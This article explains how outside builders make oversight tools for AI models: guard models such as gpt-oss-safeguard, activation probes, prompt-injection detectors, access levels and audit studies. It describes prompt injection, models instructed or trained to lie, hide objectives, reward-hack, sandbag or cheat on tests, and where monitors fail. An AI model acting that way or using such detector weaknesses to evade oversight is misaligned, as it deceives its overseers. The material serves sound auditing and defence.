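# Who builds and maintains oversight tools for AI models they did not train

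## What outside oversight tools are and what access they need

An oversight tool for AI is software that checks what a model reads, computes, writes or does, and flags or blocks something when the check fails. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out a recipe for nerve gas, and a script that sends a company's model the same question every hour to find out whether the company has changed the model without telling anyone.

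Companies that train models build tools like these for their own use, with full access to the model. Outside builders, the people and organisations who make oversight tools for models they did not train, rarely have full access, and what they can build depends on what the model's developer lets them see. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights (the billions of numbers set during training), and anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). Outsiders can send text to these closed models and get text back, but often not much else.

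### The path of a request

Take a request to summarise an email. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then go through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each list as a running total, the "residual stream", to which every layer adds something. For one token, the total after layer $\ell$ is

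$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell)}$$

where $a^{(\ell)}$ is the update from attention and $f^{(\ell)}$ is the update from a feed-forward network, which handles each token on its own.

Attention is the step that brings in information from other tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head gives a weight to the current token and every token before it, with the weights adding up to 1, and then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. At the end of the email, one head might put most of its weight on the word "summarise" at the start.

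A model's activations, also called "representations" or "hidden states", are the running totals and other numbers it computes along the way. The open model Gaperon, studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token, so recording the running total after every layer yields about 131,000 numbers for a single token.

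After the last layer, the model turns the final total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The token's logprob is the logarithm of $p_i$, so a probability of 0.5 gives a logprob of about −0.69. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token. Many recent models use this process to write reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

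An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Some of what it writes is a proposed action, such as running a command or sending an email. A surrounding program carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model as more text.

### Where each tool takes its reading

A guard model is a separate model that reads a prompt or a reply and labels it as allowed or not. It needs no access to the internals of the model it checks, so one guard can serve many models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same point about audits, noting that a test that uses only outputs does not depend on how the system works inside.

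A monitor for agents can check a proposed action before it reaches the program that would carry it out, so the monitor can stop a deletion before any files are gone. Whoever runs the agent controls this step, even when the model itself is closed.

Change detectors can use logprobs, the log probabilities a model assigns to tokens. These should stay nearly the same from run to run unless the model changes, so a shift in them is easier to spot than a change in sampled text, which varies even when the model is the same.

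Probes and sparse autoencoders need access to a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier for one property that its builder chooses beforehand, such as dishonesty. The builder collects activations from honest and dishonest replies, then fits weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high when the activations $h$ come from a dishonest reply. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. These features aren't limited to one chosen property, so people have to try to label them and work out which ones matter.

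A few detectors read attention weights. Their usual target is prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in material the model has to process, such as an email that contains the line "forward this inbox to the following address". Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, explain how one of these, Attention Tracker, works. For selected heads it computes a focus score:

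$$\text{focus} = \frac{\text{attention on the instruction}}{\text{attention on the instruction} + \text{attention on the data}}$$

If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the user's instruction and 0.2 on the email, the score is 0.75. If a hidden command shifts attention to the email and the two numbers swap, the score falls to 0.25. A low average across the heads triggers an alert. The method did well on short prompts, but when Kawasaki and Lee tried it on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with long, structured tool outputs, it did little better than chance for most of the model families they tested.

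A tool gets more information by reading further inside a model. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) orders the possible readings from innermost to outermost: updates from single components (including attention weights), the running total of those updates, token probabilities, and the meaning of the text. Each determines the next, and some information is lost at each step. In one example, a small Qwen model gives the same wrong answer to a maths question every time, so its text looks confident, but its activations lie close to a direction associated with uncertainty. But the extra information can be irrelevant. On an opinion question, the token probabilities spread over many phrasings of a single view, while a tool that compared meanings would detect the agreement immediately.

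Timing also limits what a tool can do. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, point out that a detector can block a request only if it has a score before the model starts to write. A detector that needs tokens from the reply can only report the problem or intervene after the model has started writing.

### Levels of access

Most writing on AI audits sorts access into three levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities or certain activations. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights, activations, gradients (which show how a small change in any weight or activation would change the output) and the freedom to train the model further.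 The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, where outsiders can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access slightly differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count a raw chain of thought as black-box access because it is text, although a developer can hide it. They count training on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, instead use levels of access that run from reply text to word probabilities to hidden layers, which lets them measure what each level adds.

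Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to source code, training data, documentation and the results of a developer's own tests. Full access to a model's internals doesn't include these. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that an auditor who has the weights typically still hasn't seen the training data.

Some authors describe access to logs as grey-box, which causes confusion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term for an investigator who has a system's logs, prompts and records of tool calls but no weights. Its hypothetical example is a financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can replay the prompts and trace the tool calls, but only the model's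 provider can look inside the model. A regulator who arrives afterwards has only inputs and outputs. By Casper and colleagues' definitions, the firm has black-box access to the model, however extensive its logs. It is simpler to keep "grey-box" for signals that come from the model itself and to describe access to logs separately.

The table sets out what outsiders can usually get from each kind of model.

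| What a tool may need | Open-weight model | Closed model through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Yes | Yes |
| An agent's proposed actions | Yes | Yes, for whoever runs the agent |
| Raw chain of thought | Yes | Only if the developer shows it |
| Logprobs | Yes, for every token in the vocabulary | For some models, and only the top few tokens |
| Activations and attention weights | Yes | No |
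| Gradients and further training | Yes | No gradients; training on custom data for some models |
| A version that stays the same | Yes, by keeping the files | Only while the developer keeps serving it |
| Training data and internal test results | Only if the developer publishes them | Only if the developer publishes them |

Access is most uneven in the logprobs row. A user's post in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, has a working request for the top 20 logprobs from the small model GPT-4.1 nano. But Anthropic's developer documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性* lists the logprobs field as always empty in the interface that lets OpenAI's software call Claude.

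Each "yes" in the open-weight column applies only to whoever runs the model. Gupta and Tembey call white-box access realistic for an operator who deploys an open-weight model. A customer who rents the same model from a hosting company sees only what the host's API returns, and in practice may have no more access than with a closed model.

Developers have reasons to withhold signals. Charnock and colleagues describe how an outsider can use logprobs to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and how evaluators with deep access could leak or misuse what they learn. Arranging safe access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site work would deal with most of these problems. That seems plausible for a handful of vetted evaluators, but these measures do much less for a volunteer with an API key.

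### Who the builders are

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models and publish software for testing them, and nonprofits do similar work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the range of organizations involved, with contributors from the nonprofits METR and Transluce, from MIT, Stanford and Cambridge, from the browser company Brave and from the product-testing firm UL Solutions. Security startups also contribute. Kawasaki, who wrote with a colleague at Oregon State University, works at HiddenLayer, and Gupta and Tembey work at Operant AI. Cloud companies sell filters to the customers who run models on their servers, and volunteers put monitors online for anyone to use.

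AI labs and chipmakers also build outside oversight tools. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which presents a rule-based monitor for prompt injection, cites guard models from both OpenAI and Nvidia. A lab is an outside builder whenever its guard model monitors a model that another company trained.

Access tends to depend on the type of organisation. In Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy's *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a developer's internal teams have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and academics, civil society groups and users have only black-box access. This ranking doesn't hold for open-weight models, because a student with a rented graphics processor can see more of an open-weight model than most professional auditors see of a closed one.

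### How to read a detector's score

Many of these tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Suppose a detector scores nine requests. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector catches three of the four harmful requests, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

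With AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the comparison doesn't depend on the choice of alarm level. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. The nine requests make 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

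A detector with a good AUROC can still be very hard to use. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million requests, it will catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real.

The choice of test cases matters just as much. Gupta and Tembey ran detectors on 2,000 prompt injections against an open-weight Qwen model, which followed the injected instruction in 800 of them. Attention Tracker had an overall AUROC of 0.794, and PIShield, a probe on activations, had 0.793. On the attacks that worked, Attention Tracker scored 0.949 and PIShield 0.637. On the attacks that failed, Attention Tracker scored 0.691 and PIShield 0.898. Attention Tracker is therefore the better choice for stopping successful attacks and PIShield for counting attempts, a difference that can't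 be seen in the overall figures.

### Four questions for any tool

Anyone who plans to rely on an outside tool needs to know who builds it, what access it needs, how a new model release affects it, and who is responsible when it fails.

New model releases disrupt some tools much more than others. A guard model mostly keeps working because the new model still reads and writes text. A probe fits the activations of one model, so its builder has to collect new activations and retrain it. Closed models can also change without an announced release, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that these silent updates can leave investigators unable to reproduce what they are investigating. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to state with every finding the conditions under which it stops being valid.

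It is harder to determine who is responsible for a failure. At the financial firm, the cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the firm's document store, an instruction hidden in something the assistant read, an update to the model, or a weak permission check on the transaction tool. Different parties are responsible for these faults, and an outside monitor adds its builder to them. If the monitor let the transaction through, the firm may well blame the builder, who may never have had access to the signal that would have revealed the problem.

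## How much each level of access is worth in an audit

Giving outsiders deeper access takes up a developer's staff time and raises the risk of leaks, so it matters how much an auditor gains from each level. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured the value to an auditor of access, data to learn from, and computing power. The value of access depended heavily on the question. In a bias audit, access to the model's internals adds almost nothing. An auditor who sees only the model's outputs does no better than chance at catching a developer who reports false answers.

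### How the experiment works

A small neural network plays the auditor, and the researchers vary what it gets to work with. They call this network a probe even when it reads only text, which is a wider use of the word than the usual one. The method has seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should find out, such as whether a reply is a lie.
2. Choose a score for the auditor, such as AUROC.
3. Design a probe that turns whatever the auditor can get from the model into an answer, and collect labelled examples to train it.
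4. List the auditor's resources and pick several amounts of each. Here they are the level of access $\ell$, the amount of data $n$ and the number of parameters in the probe $p$.
5. Train and test a probe at every combination of the three.
6. Repeat with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, $P(\ell, n, p)$.
7. Draw level curves, which connect the combinations that have the same score.

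Every combination on the level curve $P(\ell, n, p) = c$ gives an equally good audit. If a curve runs from deep access and little data to shallow access and plenty of data, an auditor who can't get deep access can collect more data instead. If the curves run parallel to the data axis, extra data doesn't improve the audit. $P$ is only a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, because someone may design a better probe.

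### Lie detection

The lie-detection test uses four open-weight models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies from open-weight models. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city," is true. A system prompt, the instructions a model gets before the user's message, tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. Llama, for instance, replied that Bishkek is "a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine".

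Each model has about 450 statements and 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts. Goyal and colleagues held out 30% of the statements for testing, so no test statement appears in a probe's training data.

The probe always gets the user's question, but never the system prompt. At the lowest level of access, it also gets the reply as word counts compressed into 128 numbers, plus a measure of length. The next level adds eight numbers that summarise the reply's logprobs, such as their average and minimum. Later levels add hidden layers, starting 97% of the way through the model and working back to 20%. For each layer, the probe gets the activations averaged over the whole reply and compressed to 256 numbers.

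At each new level, the researchers freeze the parts of the probe that they have already trained and add a new part, or block. The score for a reply is

$$s_\ell = b + \sum_{i=0}^{\ell} a_i \, g_i(z_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the block for level $i$, $z_i$ is the information it gets, and the weights $a_i$ and the constant $b$ set how the blocks combine. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models with the largest probe.

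| What the probe gets | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and logprobs | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, logprobs and the layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, logprobs and six layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The layer nearest the output adds 0.13 on average over the whole experiment, and each further layer adds 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and that one layer (0.92) slightly outperforms an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). A probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035. The gain for each deeper layer includes only what it adds to the layers before it, so a middle layer might have done just as well if it had come first.

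The averages hide large differences between models. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller probe, text alone scores 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Mistral is also the only model where an auditor without activations could make up for them with more transcripts. It would take about 2,800 more, since 3,000 transcripts with logprobs score 0.883 and 180 with one hidden layer score 0.884. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts with only text and logprobs score 0.884, while 100 with one hidden layer score 0.983.

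The text-only probe is a weak stand-in for a black-box auditor because it uses neither word order nor knowledge of the world. The lies in this test are wrong answers to easy questions, and a reader could catch the one about Bishkek by checking an atlas. A competent fact-checker who saw only the text should score close to 1.0, so access to the hidden layers would add almost nothing.

The hidden layers may also give the probe an unfair advantage. Goyal and colleagues collected activations by running each transcript back through its model with the system prompt included. The activations could therefore carry traces of the instruction to deceive, and a probe could learn to detect that instruction instead of the lie. The researchers raise this possibility, and it would help explain what happened when they changed the type of lie.

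### Lies the probe has not met before

The researchers tested the trained probes, without retraining, on three other sets from Liars' Bench. In the first, a user announces a plan for a cyberattack and asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In the second, the user asks for the answer itself, and the model picks a different letter from the one it normally gives. In the third, a model describes itself as the opposite of what it usually claims to be, for example as selfish instead of supportive.

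With full access and the most training data, the average AUROC is 0.99 on the type of lie the probe was trained on and 0.67 on new types. More access sometimes lowered the score. On the wrong-letter lies, Llama's score fell from 0.57 with logprobs to 0.49 with all six layers, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47. But Qwen's score on the false denials of knowledge rose from 0.63 with text to 0.87 with all layers. More training data slightly lowered the average score on new types whenever the probe used hidden layers. A likely reason is that eight logprob figures describe any reply only in general terms, while hundreds of activations contain enough detail for a probe to fit closely to one type of lie.

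Some of the drop may come from bad labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report label errors in the harm-pressure part of Liars' Bench, the source of the false denials and wrong letters. But they also found a drop in their own test, run at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and checked each model's chain of thought to confirm that it held the belief. They then compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, where 0.5 is chance. The median scores for one logprob detector and two activation probes were 0.81 to 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, and 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that showed up there.

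Better training data helps probes a lot. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes that read several layers and many tokens at once. They tested these on seven models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, and the AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight. They also tried asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the logprobs of "Yes" and "No". This much simpler method had a median score of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so white-box access offered little advantage over grey-box access in this test.

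Probes had a clearer lead in a test of AI agents secretly instructed to pursue a harmful side task. The best probe had a slightly higher AUROC than the best monitor that read only the agent's actions (0.987 versus 0.977). The gap was wider at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor running on the open-weight model Kimi K3. None of the text monitors could read the agent's chain of thought, and access to it might have narrowed the gap. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried monitors running on closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but these did worse because the providers' APIs blocked many requests. An outside builder who rents a monitor model would face the same problem.

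### Faked answers and biased averages

The other two tasks in the study by Goyal and colleagues use small simulated classifiers instead of language models. In the manipulation task, a developer reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, and the bank shows the auditor the approval the model gave a very similar applicant. The auditor has to work out that the approval was for a different applicant.

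AUROC stays at about 0.50 when the auditor sees only the word "approved", however much data or computing power the auditor has. That answer is plausible on its own, so an auditor could catch the swap only by learning to reproduce the bank's model. Averaged over the amounts of data and probe sizes, the raw score behind the decision adds 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output adds 0.06, the middle layer adds almost nothing and the layer nearest the input adds 0.05. The layer nearest the input is useful because it still holds details of the applicant that later layers discard, and a probe can compare those details with the applicant the auditor asked about. More data helps once the probe has something to compare, but only up to about 100 queries per model.

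This assumes that the bank hands over real activations from the wrong applicant. A bank willing to fake an answer might fake the activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder, because the fakes would have to be consistent across many layers, but they did not test it.

Fairness is the opposite case. Here the auditor estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

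$$\Delta = \left|\, \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0] \,\right|$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction for person $x$ and $A$ is the group. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Everything in the formula is an output, so the main difficulty is getting enough of them. With four queries, two per group, each group's approval rate can only come out as 0%, 50% or 100%. Going from four queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes, and adding access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

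The contrast between the two tasks should hold for real systems because it follows from where the information is, but the exact numbers will probably differ. Each simulated classifier takes five inputs and has 865 parameters, while the largest fairness probe has about 200,000 parameters at each level of access. By contrast, a real auditor's tools are millions of times smaller than the language model they examine. The researchers also trained their fairness probe on 1,155 classifiers whose bias they already knew, and nobody has a thousand chatbots with known bias to train on.

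### Searching for a hidden objective

In those experiments, the auditor answers a narrow question about a fixed set of cases. An open-ended investigation is harder, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

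This game is weak evidence for the value of white-box access, though people often cite it. It involved one model and one team with restricted access. The successful teams also had the training data, which is outside-the-box access, so the game can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun with AI agents in place of the human teams. It left the same question open, because tools that read the model's internals and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and many agents with pooled findings found it 42% of the time.

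Black-box tools did best in a later test on many more models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most effective added tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The tool is black-box because it uses only text, but it needs more control over the input than an ordinary chat interface gives.

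White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on models with stronger training against confessing. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder took the auditor from one success in 16 runs to eight, but the auditor succeeded 15 times with the plain-text tool. Part of the problem was that the auditor often had useful evidence and couldn't interpret it. For a model that cheated on coding tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

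The success of black-box tools also depends on how much the model reveals. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor's success with these tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model mentioned its planted bias. A model that had learned never to mention its objective would be harder to audit, and *AuditBench* suggests that white-box tools would also do poorly on it. On the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

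### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only the final output also can't tell whether good behaviour comes from the model or from a filter around it.

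*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which Cen wrote with Rohan Alur before the experiment with Goyal and Ho, takes a milder position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit and examines when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in practice and carry less risk for the developer.

The experiments favour the milder position. The stronger claim, from Casper and colleagues, holds for swapped answers but fails for fairness gaps, where a few dozen extra queries help an auditor more than access to every hidden layer. They could correctly reply that a model can pass a statistical test and still reason in a biased way, but that is a different audit question. For lies, whether their claim holds depends on the model and on how good the black-box auditor is.

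The best argument for deeper access comes from a case where a model's text can't show whether it is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A detector that reads only the text can't tell the models apart, no matter how many such denials it reads. The researchers' probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

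An auditor without access to a model's internals can still ask it other questions. One of their models steers business customers who ask about graphics processors toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and then denies doing so. An auditor might catch the steering by posing as a business customer and asking where to rent processors. The probe also needed the right setting. It caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, and 2% when the prompt described a user on the free plan, where the model behaves normally.

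Data may be a poor substitute for the other things that white-box access allows. Goyal and colleagues went no further than activations, so their results don't cover gradients or further training, which make up much of the case Casper and colleagues make. Further training looks especially useful against models that hide what they can do, known as sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which black-box tests could miss models trained to imitate a weaker model. Training these models on a single correct answer restored their full ability. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

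Goyal and colleagues want audit rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, instead of setting one level of access for everything. That fits the evidence, but the right amounts would be hard to write into a rule because they differ between models. A requirement based on Gemma, where audits work well with text alone, would give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

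## Guard models anyone can run: gpt-oss-safeguard

A guard model reads only text, so an operator can switch from a closed model such as Claude to a downloaded copy of Qwen and keep the same guard. The software around the chatbot sends each message to the guard before the chatbot gets it, and each reply to the guard before the user sees it. If the guard labels a message or reply as harmful, the software can block it or send it to a human reviewer.

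OpenAI released a guard called gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. Anyone can download it, and whoever runs it writes the rules it applies.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Older guard models come with their rules built in. Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023, as part of a set of safety tools that Willison described in *Announcing Purple Llama*. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper that catalogues guard models, reports that Meta made it by training a Llama 2 model on 13,997 labelled examples. Later versions work in much the same way. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, lists the categories it violates. The categories follow the industry group MLCommons's standard list of hazards.

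OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is never given the written policy behind its training labels. It has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples have in common, so changing the policy requires more training. gpt-oss-safeguard takes both the policy and the content as input, reasons about how the policy applies, and then labels the content.

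Suppose a forum for an online game adopts this policy: "Label a post 1 if it offers, requests or links to software for cheating in online matches. Label it 0 if it only discusses cheating." A user then posts: "Last month's aimbot still works after the patch. Message me for the link."

Llama Guard's categories cover hazards such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Cheating in a game isn't among them, so Llama Guard would probably label the post safe. To change that, the forum would need to collect examples of posts about cheating and retrain the model.

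With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum's software puts the policy in the part of the prompt for the developer's instructions and the post in the part for the user's message. The model might reason that the post offers a working cheat and that the exception for discussion doesn't apply, then output 1. If the forum later decides to allow cheats in practice matches, a moderator adds a sentence to the policy, and the new rule applies from the next post.

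OpenAI first developed this method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company trained the model on labelling tasks and rewarded it when its judgments matched those of human experts.

The written reasoning helps a moderator find the sentence in a policy that the model misread. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy, so it is less reliable as an explanation of why a user's post was removed.

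### OpenAI's own evaluation

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests of the guard's two sizes. In the main one, each model got several policies at once and had to label a text under all of them. An answer counted only if every label was right. The other two tests used public datasets, which OpenAI scored with F1. F1 combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flags that are right:

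$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Model | Every policy right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (base model) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

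A model can score 46.3% and still label individual policies correctly much more often. If it labelled each policy correctly 86% of the time and its errors were independent, it would label five policies all correctly only 47% of the time.

The extra training clearly helped, since both sizes beat their base models by more than 11 points on the main test. The smaller guard also beat gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, but only by 0.4 points, and the technical report doesn't give the number of test cases, so the difference could be noise. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking beat both guards. The main test also used OpenAI's own labels, which may favour a model that OpenAI trained to agree with its experts.

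OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be better for complex risks. But in its launch post, it also recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for highly nuanced subjects that smaller classifiers handle poorly. These recommendations are consistent if the choice depends on how much labelled data is available. A new forum with no labelled posts can start with a written policy, while a large platform can train its own classifier on years of moderators' decisions.

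### Size and delay

The larger guard has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them per token, and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion per token. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a documentation page from the software company Mozilla.ai, calls the smaller model the practical default. OpenAI's results support that choice, because the larger model scored only 2.7 points higher on the main test and no higher on the public datasets.

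The reasoning causes most of the delay. Models that reason before they label can write hundreds of tokens per decision, according to ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that publishes free safety software. If the operator checks a reply before showing it, the user has to wait for the guard model to write all those tokens.

OpenAI also limits what Safety Reasoner reviews. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. In some cases it runs while the user carries on, and OpenAI steps in afterwards if it finds something unsafe. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

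Newer guards read a written policy without reasoning about it at length. The startup Zentropi released CoPE-B-A4B in May 2026. It answers with a single token, and in ROOST's tests it took less than a second even with a long policy. In August, Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presented a guard with 3 billion parameters that runs on a 16 GB graphics processor. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, and the guard applies softmax to the logits for the two answers to get a score between 0 and 1. The operator can move the threshold on that score, but gpt-oss-safeguard gives only a verdict, so its operator has to reword the policy and test it again.

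Mistral's own tests suggest that the saving comes with little loss of accuracy. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that Mistral's guard, also called Shieldstral, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both average an F1 of 84.9% on standard text benchmarks. On categories that Mistral designed to differ from Shieldstral's training data, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scores 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%.

### When harm is rare

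The earlier example of one harmful request in 10,000 produced almost nothing but false alarms, and most alarms are still false when harm is ten times as common. If 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 messages are harmful, a guard with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate catches 900 of them and flags 9,990 harmless ones. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. In general, for recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of harmful messages,

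$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because harmful examples make up a large part of them. On a test set where half the messages are harmful, the same guard would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94, compared with an F1 of 0.15 on the platform. An operator can therefore learn very little from a benchmark F1 of 84.9% about how many false alarms to expect.

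A second guard can remove many of these false alarms. If gpt-oss-safeguard reviewed the 10,890 flagged messages with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first guard's, it would keep 810 harmful messages and about 100 harmless ones. About 89% of the remaining flags would be correct, and the slow model would have processed only about 1% of the traffic. However, overall recall would fall to 81%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a harmless message that one guard wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by another.

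### Who maintains what

OpenAI made the gpt-oss-safeguard weights and decides whether to release new ones. On the download page, it commits to using feedback from users and working with ROOST's community on future releases. But in June 2026 OpenAI still described the models as a research preview on its help page, and in August the download page had only the original two. OpenAI doesn't serve the models through its own API, and it offers no help with copies that other people run.

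ROOST, which launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding, supports the community around gpt-oss-safeguard and tested the model with OpenAI before its release. ROOST's Model Community publishes guides and sample datasets and holds office hours every two weeks, where safety teams can talk to the people who make the models. It prefers licences that allow commercial use and put no limits on what users do with a model's outputs, partly because platforms have to report some of the material they find, such as child sexual abuse images.

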